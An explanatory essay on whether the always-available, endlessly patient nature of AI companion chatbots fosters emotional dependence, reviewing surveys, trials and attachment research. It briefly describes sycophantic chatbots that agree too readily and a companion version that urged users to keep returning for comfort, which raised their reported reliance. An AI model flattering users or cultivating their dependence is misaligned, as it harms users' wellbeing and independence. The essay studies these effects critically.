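# Constant availability in AI companions and the risk of dependence

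## What is the worry about a companion that never tires?

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional company. Replika, one of the earliest, launched in 2017, and people now also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Unlike a person, a chatbot answers at any hour, goes over the same trouble any number of times, and can keep a record of whatever the user types. Much of the disagreement among researchers about how companions affect people comes from these traits. Some think the traits make people dependent on the software and draw them away from one another, while others think they mostly give people company that nobody else was going to provide.

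Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and writes to a chatbot about it at three in the morning, for the fourth night in a row. A friend would probably have taken her call on the first night. By the fourth, the friend is asleep with the phone off, or answers and tells her, a little curtly, that she ought to talk to her sister. Either response hurts a bit, but it might also prompt her to ring her sister. The chatbot replies within seconds, as warmly as it did on the first night, and asks how she is feeling about the quarrel now.

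### What people are writing to, and how many do it

The kind of chatbot matters. An AI companion, in the strict sense, is one that people build or use mainly for company, such as Replika or Character.AI. A therapeutic agent is designed to treat or ease a mental health problem with methods from psychotherapy. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, handles any task, and people use it for personal problems as well as work. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, separates these types because the evidence for one does not carry over to another. The evidence is strongest for therapeutic agents, where it supports short-term relief of symptoms in some settings. There is still little evidence that companions reduce loneliness for long.

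Most emotional use of AI happens on general assistants. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial that began in spring 2025. Over the previous twelve months, a third (33%) had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support. Some 8% of the whole sample did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey found that 68% had used general-purpose AI for this, compared with 5% for products designed for companionship. General assistants also show relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings, disclosing things about themselves and showing signs of investment in the user. The same researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for this behaviour, and the average rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale.

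Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on who counts as a user. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults online as "AI companion users", including people who chat with an AI to amuse themselves. Only a fifth of these users, or about 5% of adults online, had turned to an AI when lonely. Of all the users in the 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, for any purpose, and 8% had used Character.AI.

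Younger people use AI this way at least as much. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

### What a friend runs out of

Relational limits are the bounds on what one person can give another, most obviously time. Friends sleep and have jobs, and a therapist has other clients. One person who wrote to the Imagining the Digital Future Center called AI "an entity with no schedule conflicts". A chatbot's availability (how often, how quickly and for how long someone can reach it) has no comparable limit, apart from outages and subscription message caps.

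Patience, the willingness to go over the same thing again without showing strain or withdrawing, is different from having time. A friend with a free evening can still be tired of hearing about someone's sister, and usually shows it through shorter answers or a change of subject before giving up. A chatbot doesn't tire between the first telling and the fourth, and it responds to both in the same way unless its makers have trained or instructed it to treat repetition differently.

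A chatbot may remember far less than a friend or far more, depending on a setting. With memory off, each conversation starts from nothing, so the software treats a user's fourth telling of the same thing as the first. With memory on, the system stores a record and draws on it later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a second model summarised each conversation (facts about the user, preferences, emotions, advice already given), and the software added those summaries to the chatbot's instructions for the next session. A chatbot with memory could therefore in principle point out that the user has said the same thing four nights in a row, if its designers chose to have it do so.

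Friends also have needs of their own. A friend will eventually want to talk about her own problems, such as a divorce. A chatbot has no such problems, so the user doesn't have to listen in return. However, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that people who became emotionally dependent on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to look after.

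Finally, a friend can leave over how someone treats them, but a chatbot will not, unless its makers have given it some way to end a conversation. The company behind it can still alter or withdraw it, and Li and colleagues point out that providers change their models all the time, so a companion's personality may shift. But these updates happen however the user behaves, whereas a friend often leaves for reasons the other person could have done something about.

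### The argument, and the case against it

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* puts the worry compactly. AI companions "never tire and never demand anything in return", and according to Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, such unflagging support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

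1. Other people's limits do useful work in a relationship. A friend's fatigue pushes someone towards a decision, a friend's absence sends her to a second friend or back to her own resources, and a friend's needs give her a chance to be of use.
2. AI companions lack these limits, or have them only weakly.
3. People prefer a partner who lacks them, above all when they are upset.
4. So people come to depend on the AI and lose touch with others.

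The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the time and emotional effort going to the AI would otherwise have gone to people. It also combines dependence on the AI with withdrawal from people, which can occur separately. Someone might be unable to sleep without talking to a chatbot and still see her friends every weekend.

The second premise is close to true, but the third is weaker than it sounds. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the AI companion users in its survey whom they would rather talk to, 11% chose AI, 59% chose friends and family, and 27% valued both about equally. Still, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, so some may prefer AI for certain subjects even if they don't prefer it overall. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which usage figures cannot establish. The main support for that premise comes from attachment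 research, which studies lasting bonds with the people we turn to in distress.

The argument against this worry is that most limits on people's availability are simply shortages, and I suspect most people feel its pull at three in the morning. A friend who is asleep isn't teaching anybody anything. Nobody defends waiting lists for therapy on the ground that waiting builds character, and people don't see an all-night helpline as a threat to friendship. Dependence isn't harmful in itself either, since people depend on their glasses without being harmed by it.

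Besides, some users may have nobody else to talk to. One respondent to the Elon survey wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and relied on AI for social needs. Another had no friends and wrote, "I imagine if I did I'd rather chat with them". The premise that AI displaces human contact looks false for these two, since they had little to displace. It may also be false for more sociable people. In the Gallup survey that Gault describes, six in ten said they often or always scroll through online content when lonely. If the chatbot replaces an hour of short videos, it doesn't reduce their time with friends.

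Fewer young users are friendless than this defence suggests. Only about 7% of Gallup's sample lacked a strong in-person friendship, so even if all of them used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. Companion use has also evidently not made most of these users lose their friends. But even users with strong friendships may have nobody awake to talk to at night.

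The two sides would probably agree about more if they considered each limit separately. A friend's growing impatience with the fourth retelling seems useful, because the woman could learn from it that she is repeating herself without making progress. That is no reason to keep the limit set by a friend's sleeping hours, which seems to make the friend less available without teaching her anything similar.

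### Dependence, problematic use and heavy use

Researchers distinguish emotional dependence from problematic use, though everyday talk of "addiction" mixes them up. Emotional dependence is needing the AI to manage feelings and being distressed when it is absent. Fang and colleagues measured it with statements such as "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". This measure is a little awkward for testing whether availability causes dependence, because availability is already part of it. Problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that harms sleep, work or relationships. A typical survey statement is "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success". *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related study from OpenAI and MIT, lists preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and mood modification among the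 signs of problematic use.

Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses AI. Kirk and colleagues surveyed how often people turn to AI for company, with answers ranging from "Every day" to "Never". Fang and colleagues estimated minutes of use per day. Their participants averaged 5.32 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so "heavy" use in that study is light compared with that of someone who stays up talking to a companion four nights in a row.

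Heavy use and dependence do not always go together. An accountant who has ChatGPT open all day may not be dependent on it, while someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a night could be if they cannot settle without it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 about general-purpose chatbots. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but their scores as a group on existing scales did not indicate dependence. Participants associated dependence with constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks. Those who described themselves as dependent gave a median answer of 2 out of 5 on using chatbots to manage feelings.

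In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, often without defining them. A percentage for "AI dependence" therefore means little unless the reader knows what participants were asked. A high score is also not a diagnosis. Milton and colleagues warn that scales modelled on substance addiction may treat ordinary habits as symptoms.

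### Why a trial can show cause and a survey usually cannot

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI may have made them lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may have caused both. Gallup's researchers said they could not tell which from their data, and a survey that questions each person only once is not enough to tell. Questioning the same people again later helps establish the order of events, but it doesn't rule out a common cause such as the move. Most of the 37 studies in the review by Dagnino and colleagues questioned people only once.

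A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Lonely people, shy people and people who have just moved are then spread roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the most likely cause is whatever the researchers varied between them.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations, for 28 days. Comparisons between those groups can show cause. But participants chose how long to chat beyond a requested five minutes a day, so the finding that people who chatted longer ended up lonelier and more dependent is a correlation, like Gallup's. Everyone in the study also had a chatbot, so an average change over the four weeks might have come from the chatbot or from the time of year.

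Kirk and colleagues randomised how strongly the AI sought a relationship, whether it had memory and what people talked about, in weekday sessions of five to ten minutes. Neither trial compared a chatbot that was unavailable at night with one that was always available, so neither can isolate the effect of round-the-clock availability.

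## What does attachment research say about a partner who is always there?

The closest evidence on availability itself comes from research on people. For more than half a century, attachment researchers have compared parents and partners who respond promptly with those who don't. Some findings suggest a partner who reliably answers makes people more independent, while others suggest a partner can respond too closely.

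### How an attachment works

John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist, proposed that infants have an inborn system for keeping a protective adult within reach. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, describe this system as a controller that works rather like a thermostat. The child keeps track of how accessible the adult is. When a threat or separation pushes that estimate below a certain level, the child cries, reaches or crawls after the adult, and stops once the adult seems close enough again. Bowlby first treated "close enough" as a physical distance, and later as the child's own judgement that the adult is available. Most researchers now treat it as a feeling of security.

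"Threat" is a broad term here, since Bowlby's list of triggers includes tiredness, illness, pain, hunger, unfamiliar surroundings and an attachment figure who fails to respond. The woman who writes to a chatbot about her sister at three in the morning, tired and alone, is in much the state the attachment system exists to deal with.

An attachment figure provides a safe haven, meaning comfort in distress, and a secure base, meaning the confidence to explore because there is somebody to come back to. A toddler who falls over and runs to her father for a hug is using him as a safe haven. When she returns to the climbing frame, glancing back to check that he is still on the bench, she is using him as a secure base. If he walks out of sight, she will probably protest, which researchers call separation distress.

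Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who worked with Bowlby, devised a laboratory test of these bonds called the Strange Situation. As *Exploring the Links between the Quality of Early Mother-Infant Interactions* describes it, a parent leaves and returns several times, and the baby spends some of the time alone or with a stranger. Secure babies often protest when the parent leaves, but they settle soon after the parent returns and go back to playing. Avoidant babies show little distress and tend to ignore the returning parent. Anxious babies, also called resistant, are very upset and hard to console, and may alternate between clinging to the parent and pushing them away. Later researchers added a disorganised pattern for babies with no consistent strategy.

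Psychologists usually measure two attachment tendencies in adults by questionnaire. Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear of abandonment, with a habit of watching for signs of it and seeking reassurance. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness.

The theory explains these patterns by what people have learned to expect. A child whose parent usually responds doesn't need to keep checking that the parent is there. A child whose parent responds unpredictably does better to cry loudly and stay close, because that sometimes gets a response. If unreliable care causes clinging, as the theory holds, then someone with a completely reliable partner should presumably cling less.

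### Prompt responses and later independence

Silvia Bell and Ainsworth tested a version of this idea in a 1972 study of 26 mothers and babies, whom they observed at home through the first year. Babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently cried less in later months and were better at communicating in other ways. Many people at the time expected the opposite, because they thought picking up a crying baby rewarded the crying.

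That finding has not held up well. Jacob Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd disputed the analysis in 1977. Frans Hubbard and Marinus van IJzendoorn then repeated the study in the Netherlands with 50 mother-baby pairs. In 1991 they reported that babies whose mothers more often ignored their crying in the early weeks went on to cry less often. Crying is also an ambiguous measure of security, since a baby may cry less because she feels safe or because she has stopped expecting anyone to come. Studies that measure attachment itself have had mixed results too. *Exploring the Links* cites one that linked lower maternal sensitivity (reading a baby's signals less well) to disorganised attachment, and another that found no link between early maternal behaviour and later security.

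For adults, the most relevant work is *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (Feeney, 2007), which reports two studies of couples that tested whether accepting a partner's dependence makes the partner more or less dependent. Feeney asked both members of each couple about this and watched how they behaved together in the laboratory. She also varied the help that people received from their partners while working on a task of their own, and followed couples for six months to see how far they pursued goals independently. Across these methods, people whose partners accepted their dependence were more self-sufficient.

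This is the best argument in attachment research against the worry that AI companions foster dependence. If a husband who takes his wife's distress seriously makes her readier to manage without him, a chatbot that does the same might have the same effect. But Feeney studied acceptance of dependence "when needed", such as a sensitive response to signs of distress, which may differ from being available for every passing doubt. The six-month results could also reflect how well some couples get on, if people in happy relationships are both more accepting and more independent.

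These results also may not apply to AI companions. The partners in Feeney's studies and the mothers in Bell and Ainsworth's all slept, got tired and had wants of their own. The studies compare more responsive people with less responsive ones, and a companion that replies to every message within seconds is far more responsive than any of them. At that level the trend may continue, level off or reverse, and studies of human couples cannot show which.

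### The case for falling short

Several theorists have argued that a caregiver can be too responsive. Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, wrote in the 1950s of the "good enough" mother, who adapts almost completely to her newborn and then less and less as the child becomes able to cope with her failures. If she kept adapting perfectly, the child would have little reason to learn that the world is separate from his wishes. The psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut proposed a related idea, "optimal frustration". When a generally reliable caregiver lets a child down in small, bearable ways, the child gradually takes over some of what the caregiver used to do, such as soothing him.

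Both men based these ideas on clinical work and did not measure anything. Their theories also support the case for human limits less than they first appear to. The mother Winnicott describes is almost constantly available at first, and she fails the child more only as the child becomes able to cope. A friend whose phone is off at three in the morning hasn't adjusted her absence to what anyone can cope with, and she might be unavailable on the one night when it does real harm.

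Edward Tronick, a developmental psychologist, studied mismatches between mothers and babies. In his still-face procedure, a mother plays with her baby, goes blank and unresponsive for a short time, then resumes playing. Tronick also found that ordinary mothers and babies are out of step for much of normal play, and he argued that babies learn from repairing these mismatches. According to *From Early Micro-Temporal Interaction Patterns to Child Cortisol Levels*, later studies found that the time a pair takes to repair a mismatch is related to how the infant regulates behaviour and stress hormones. On Tronick's account, the benefit comes from the repair, so we would not expect an unrepaired mismatch to help.

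Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) ran the most direct test of whether a partner can be too responsive. They recorded 88 four-month-olds face to face with their mothers and with a stranger, at home and in a laboratory. They also recorded mothers with strangers, which brought the total to 410 recordings. *Review of Rhythms of Dialogue in Infancy* (Auerbach, 2004) explains the method. Software sorted each moment into one of four states: both silent, only the adult vocalising, only the infant vocalising, or both at once. The researchers then calculated how well each partner's timing predicted the other's, beyond what the other's own rhythm already predicted. They called this coordination and compared it with how the babies behaved in the Strange Situation at twelve months.

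Babies in the middle of the range were the most secure. Both loose and tight coordination predicted insecurity, and tight coordination with the mother predicted the disorganised pattern in particular. In a commentary on the study, the psychiatrist Daniel Stern suggested that the middle of the range is best for play, which needs some unpredictability. *Disentangling the Dyadic Dance*, a systematic review of research on mothers and infants, describes a similar result from Beebe and colleagues: moderate contingency (how far one partner's behaviour depends on the other's) predicted security, while high and low contingency predicted insecurity. Beebe was involved in both, so the second result is weaker confirmation than one from an unconnected laboratory would be.

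The study by Jaffe's team gives only weak grounds for concluding that a chatbot which tracks its user perfectly will make the user insecure. One reason, pointed out by Auerbach, who admired the work, is that the team ran many significance tests without correcting for the number, so some of the patterns may be due to chance.

The results with the stranger are a bigger difficulty, because how closely baby and stranger coordinated predicted the baby's later attachment just as well as how closely baby and mother did. A stranger who meets a baby for a recording session can hardly have made that baby insecure. More likely, the baby arrived with a style of interacting that showed up with anyone. This fits Jaffe's proposal in Science News' *Babies may thrive on wordless conversation* that some babies time their sounds rigidly to ease the anxiety that such exchanges cause them. If he is right, very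 tight coordination is a sign of an uneasy baby, and making an adult less responsive would not help that baby.

The best amount of coordination also depended on the outcome. Jaffe and colleagues found that babies who coordinated tightly, rather than moderately, with the stranger in the laboratory scored highest on a test of mental development at twelve months.

### Being reachable and being in step

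The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Bell and Ainsworth, and to some extent Feeney, studied whether somebody responds when needed. Jaffe and colleagues studied how closely two people coordinate with each other when they are face to face. Every adult in their recordings was available for the whole session, whether the coordination was loose or tight. Their finding has no direct bearing on whether a chatbot should answer at three in the morning, though it may bear on how the chatbot behaves once the conversation has started.

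Constant availability and constant agreement are separate traits, since a partner who is reachable at any hour can still disagree, misunderstand, or ask an unwelcome question. Too much agreement is the more worrying trait in AI companions. Dagnino and colleagues describe "sycophancy", the tendency of language models to mirror a user's opinions and agree too readily, as producing a conversational partner that rarely challenges anyone. If Tronick is right that people gain from working through a mismatch, a user gains little from a partner that gives way immediately. Developers could train a companion to agree less without making it less available.

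In attachment theory, an attachment figure comforts a person and also encourages them to go out again, a requirement that discussions of companions often overlook. A partner who only comforts is a safe haven but not a secure base. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, including Feeney, 2022) describes a good partner as supporting both independence and dependence. In the example of the quarrelling sisters, a chatbot that comforts the woman and then helps her work out what to say on the phone in the morning supports both. One that comforts her and asks how she feels about the quarrel now, and again the next night, supports only her dependence. Both chatbots are available all night, so availability alone doesn't determine which kind of partner she has.

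*Human-AI attachment*, a theoretical paper, describes AI systems that appear to be "ideal substitutes for interpersonal relationships", partly because they obey unconditionally and respond without criticism. Such a partner could hardly be a secure base. Bowlby's attachment figure was "stronger and wiser", as a parent needs to be to reassure a frightened child that a dog is harmless and she can go and play. The child would struggle to get that confidence from someone who would have agreed just as readily that the dog was dangerous.

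### Does a bond with an AI count as attachment?

All of this assumes that people can form attachments to software in the first place. People certainly grow fond of it, but attachment is a narrower term than fondness. Ainsworth listed five marks of what she called an affectional bond, and Khan and Blagrove apply them to artificial partners:

1. It persists over time.
2. It is to a particular figure, whom nobody else can replace.
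3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay close to the figure or in contact.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

An affectional bond becomes an attachment only if the person also seeks security from the figure, using it as a safe haven and a secure base. A man who loves and misses an old school friend but would never think of calling him in a crisis has an affectional bond without attachment.

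Nothing in this list requires the figure to be human. Khan and Blagrove cite research on pets and an argument by Granqvist and colleagues that believers' relationships with God meet the criteria for attachment. Prayer resembles talking to an AI companion in that a believer can do it at any hour without tiring the listener.

Khan and Blagrove then reviewed a selection of published studies of people with robots and other artificial agents, and found that none had shown an attachment. Many of the studies that described "bonds" had observed people in a single session, which is too short to show that anything persists. The evidence is better for persistence and separation distress, since users have grieved when a company changed or withdrew a companion. Kirk and colleagues also looked for separation distress in their trial. Constant availability makes this distress hard to study, because researchers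 mostly have to wait for outages and updates to observe a separation. Even then, a chatbot that stops responding is also a broken product, so it takes some care to tell distress from ordinary irritation.

The evidence is thinnest for the requirement that the bond be to one particular figure. To meet it, a person must prefer their own AI to an equally capable alternative. Khan and Blagrove point out that software allows an unusually clean test. Researchers could copy an agent exactly, which is impossible with a human friend, then give the copy the user's history or withhold it, and see which agent the user chooses.

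One study hints that some AI companions are replaceable. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw the chatbot differently from their own companions at first, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. If a generic chatbot can come to seem like someone's companion after three conversations, it might be able to take the companion's place. This is only a hint, because the researchers asked how participants perceived the two and did not make them choose one.

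Availability matters less in forming an attachment than one might expect. Khan and Blagrove note that in the first study to follow attachments as they formed, the figure an infant chose was not reliably the adult who did most of the routine care, so being there most often did not make someone the attachment figure. This counts against any simple argument that people will become attached to a chatbot because it is always available or because they spend many hours using it.

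To test whether an agent serves as a safe haven or a secure base, researchers would have to watch what people do. Khan and Blagrove suggest giving someone an insoluble puzzle over several sessions. The person's own agent would be absent, present but silent, or present and encouraging, and in another condition a matched substitute would take its place. If the person keeps trying for longer when their own agent is there, and the substitute has no such effect, the agent is working as a secure base.

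### What the questionnaires measure

Nearly all researchers use questionnaires. Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, began by asking 56 Chinese adults who had used AI which attachment functions it served for them. They reported that 52% sought closeness to AI, 77% used it as a safe haven and 75% as a secure base.

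Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Each function had two questions, and a yes to either was enough. The safe-haven figure, 77%, is 43 people. Of these, 42 would count on AI for advice and only 11 wanted it with them when upset or down, so the question about being upset added just one person. The figure therefore mostly reflects people asking for advice, which is very different from seeking comfort. The secure-base figure looks like a mistake, because nine people would tell AI first about an achievement and 22 felt they could always count on it, which makes at most 31 people, or 55%.

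Yang and Oshio then built a seven-item scale and collected 242 usable responses from a new sample. The scale has two parts, modelled on the two adult tendencies: avoidance towards AI, which covers reluctance to open up to it, and anxiety towards AI, which covers wanting more affection from it. One anxiety item is about wishing that the AI returned the user's feelings with equal strength. The average anxiety score was 2.26 out of 7, so people tended to disagree with these statements.

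The anxiety part has no item about abandonment, although fear of abandonment is central to attachment anxiety between people. Yang and Oshio explain that people seldom fear that an AI will leave them, because it is "perpetually available" and cannot reject anyone of its own accord. That leaves a need for reassurance and a worry that the response will fall short. This suggests that constant availability may remove an anxious person's fear that nobody will answer, but does not ease the suspicion that the one who answers doesn't really care. That suspicion is harder to dismiss with a chatbot than with a friend.

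Khan and Blagrove found two questionnaires that are both named the AI Attachment Scale but share no underlying structure. One includes questions about a secure base, but it measures whether people think they have one, not whether they explore more when the AI is available. In a review of 51 papers, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) argues for separating attachment from dependence. An attachment to an AI can be important to someone and do no harm. Yan reserves "dependence" for cases where people have lost some control over their use or their use is damaging their lives, and a high score on an attachment scale is not evidence of either.

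### Are anxiously attached people more at risk?

People who fear that their friends will tire of them would probably find an AI companion unusually attractive, because it is always available.

The strongest result comes from China. Heng and Zhang (2025), in *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, analysed questionnaires from 504 people aged 17 to 54, with an average age between 22 and 23. Attachment anxiety correlated with problematic use at 0.475, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is substantial for a psychological survey, and means that differences in one statistically account for about 23% of the differences in the other. Emotional attachment to the AI correlated with problematic use more strongly, at 0.8. Heng and Zhang interpret these results to mean that anxious people first become emotionally attached to the AI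 and then use it problematically. But each person answered all the questionnaires only once, so this order comes from their theory rather than the data. The correlation of 0.8 may also mean that the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing.

The link between attachment anxiety and problematic use appeared mainly in people who tend to see human qualities in things that aren't human. Among participants low in this tendency, attachment anxiety did not predict problematic use once the analysis accounted for emotional attachment. This makes sense if anxiously attached people want somebody who cares, because a person who regards the chatbot as a text generator has less to gain from its patient replies.

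An American survey, *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026), found a much weaker link with attachment anxiety. It covered 361 chatbot users in December 2025, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. People higher in attachment anxiety did not use chatbots more often or find them more comforting. They were somewhat more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people, but the correlation was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. In Yang and Oshio's sample, too, anxiety towards AI was unrelated to how often people used it, and its correlation with general attachment anxiety was only 0.17.

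Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team asked. Frequency of use includes use for work, while Heng and Zhang asked about failed attempts to cut down, which are much closer to the dependence people worry about. Differences in the questions don't explain the result on comfort as easily, because Greenwood and Shang asked directly whether chatbots were a great source of emotional support. They suggest that chatbots may appeal to insecure people because they are easy to talk to, without giving them much comfort. If so, some anxious users might keep returning to a chatbot that isn't helping them, but participants answered Greenwood and Shang's survey only once, so it didn't track whether this happens.

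Across the wider literature, Dagnino and colleagues found that emotional dependence on AI is associated with anxious attachment, and also with seeing the AI as warm, reliable and available. The link with perceived availability is the finding here most relevant to the worry about a partner who is always there, but it is weak evidence that availability causes dependence. People who rely on a chatbot have more reason to notice that it is always available, and some dependence scales, such as Fang and colleagues', include availability.

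None of these surveys can show whether anxious people choose chatbots or whether chatbots make people anxious. Yan counted 22 papers with direct evidence on how people use conversational AI and what is associated with that use, and rated 16 of them weak and six moderate as evidence of cause and effect. It is perhaps more likely that anxious people choose chatbots, since attachment anxiety is a fairly stable trait and most adults had theirs before they used one. In that case, attachment anxiety would help predict who turns to an AI at night, but it would still be unclear whether a year of getting replies makes them calmer or needier.

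## How could endless patience make someone dependent?

Psychologists have several explanations of how a year of patient replies could make someone needier, but most come from studies of partners, friends and patients, long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Researchers have observed some of the processes they describe in people using AI, but have only inferred the rest from those earlier studies.

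### Relief as a reward

The simplest explanation is what learning theory calls negative reinforcement. People tend to repeat whatever stops an unpleasant feeling, especially when the relief comes quickly. If messaging a chatbot ends a worry within two minutes, the person will probably message it again when the next worry comes.

The person also doesn't learn that many worries fade on their own, because people learn this by having a worry and doing nothing about it. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes how reassurance lowers anxiety only for a while, and how the fear survives because the person never finds out that the feared thing wouldn't have happened anyway.

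The woman who has quarrelled with her sister might start to worry at eight in the evening that her sister will never forgive her. The numbers in this example are invented. If nobody reassures her, the worry fades in 40 minutes and stays away for the night. If somebody tells her that sisters always make up, it fades in two minutes but comes back 20 minutes later, when she starts to wonder how that person could know.

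A woman texts a friend about a worry at 8:00, 8:22 and 8:44 and gets a kind answer each time. When she texts again at 9:06, the friend has had enough and doesn't reply. Without an answer, the worry fades after 40 minutes, at 9:46. On another evening, she takes the same worry to an AI. It answers every time, so she is still asking at 11:40.

| By midnight | Friend | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions she asks | 4 | 11 |
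| Answers she gets | 3 | 11 |
| Minutes she spends worrying | 46 | 22 |
| Times the worry fades without an answer | 1 | 0 |

With the AI, she has a better evening and worries less than half as much. But it has rewarded her eleven times for asking, and she hasn't once seen the worry go away by itself. If the theory is right, she will ask sooner on later nights as a result and feel less able to wait.

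The example favors the friend, though, because it assumes that the woman's worry fades after the unanswered text just as it would have if she had never asked. She might instead start to worry that her friend is now angry with her too.

Researchers have shown that talking to AI chatbots can bring relief, but the idea that this relief teaches people to come back sooner and more often remains an inference. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who talked to a chatbot felt better straight afterwards than people who wrote in a journal, especially when the topic was negative. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, found that people who used chatbots for their mental health did so mainly to manage emotions and ease acute discomfort. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel,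 Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles and found that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms, but that correlation would also appear if people with more symptoms had more to ask about.

### Two kinds of comfort

Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, came closer to testing what people take away from being comforted. Wang recruited 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, and asked each to recall a recent everyday event that had left them feeling disappointed, worried or excluded. The participants then had a three-turn conversation with a companion running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

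Participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Both acknowledged the user's feeling. The guidance version offered another way to see the event, helped the user choose one practical step and stressed that they could manage. The reassurance version soothed the user, stressed that it would still be there to listen and encouraged them to come back for comfort. Participants found the two about equally warm and helpful. Negative feelings also fell by about the same amount, 1.67 points with guidance and 1.61 with reassurance on a scale from 1 to 7.

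The groups differed only after they no longer had the AI. After a three-minute filler task, everyone read about a new setback, wrote down how they would deal with it, and rated their feelings before and after writing. Negative feelings fell by 0.99 points in the guidance group and 0.71 in the reassurance group. Raters who didn't know who was in which group scored the guidance group's answers slightly higher (7.92 against 7.56 out of 12). People in the reassurance group felt more strongly that they would need the AI to feel better next time (4.32 against 3.31 out of 7) and were more inclined to rely on it (3.68 against 3.05).

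Those last two results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the chatbot had just told these people to come back. When Wang dropped the questions that most closely echoed the chatbot's instructions, the gaps shrank by about a quarter and a third but didn't disappear. At the end, participants could either ask for another AI reply or carry on alone with some written guidance. About 37% of the reassurance group and 28% of the guidance group asked for the AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

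Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the results can't show whether reassurance made people worse at coping or guidance made them better. Wang also points out that three turns cannot establish dependence. Both versions were equally patient, since each gave three replies and stopped. The difference came from what the chatbot encouraged people to do. Its makers could change that without making it less willing to talk.

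### When the friend is part of the problem

The best-known theory of reassurance seeking is a theory of depression. Coyne (1985), in *Toward an Interactional Description of Depression*, a paper first published in 1976, argued that a depressed person and the people around them can trap one another. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Someone suffers a loss, such as a break-up or a demotion, and shows distress, partly to find out where they stand with others.
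2. Friends and family reassure them.
3. The person can't tell whether the others mean it or are only saying what the distress demanded, and so seeks reassurance again.
4. The others become irritated but feel too guilty to show it. They go on saying kind things in a tone that no longer fits the words.
5. The person notices the mismatch, takes it as a sign of rejection and shows more distress. Some of the others withdraw, which seems to confirm it.

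Coyne describes a student therapist who kept adding sessions when a client complained of feeling worthless, and who told the client that she loved her. When the client suggested that in that case they should spend the night together, the therapist panicked and ended the treatment. The therapist had promised more patience than she had, and the client kept coming to the old appointments.

Thomas Joiner, an American psychologist, and several colleagues developed a four-item questionnaire to measure how often people seek assurance that others truly care about them. In *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, Joiner and Metalsky reported six studies. In one, they followed people who had no depressive symptoms at the start, and those who later developed some had initially scored higher on reassurance seeking than those who didn't.

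*Vulnerability to depressive symptoms* (Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner, 2007) tested whether the loss of support matters as much as Coyne thought. The researchers questioned 111 students twice, five weeks apart. Students who sought a lot of reassurance developed more depressive symptoms only if they had also become less satisfied with the support they got. Reassurance seeking alone did not predict depressive symptoms. The effect was modest. Earlier symptoms accounted for 65% of the variation in later ones, and the combination of reassurance seeking and lost support raised this to 68%. The combination did not predict anxiety.

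This challenges the view that a friend's limits are helpful. In Coyne's theory, the friend's fatigue helps make the person ill. A chatbot doesn't get irritated, so it won't hide irritation or withdraw because of it. If the students in Haeffel's study are typical, a person who keeps asking but never loses support may come to little harm, at least from depression.

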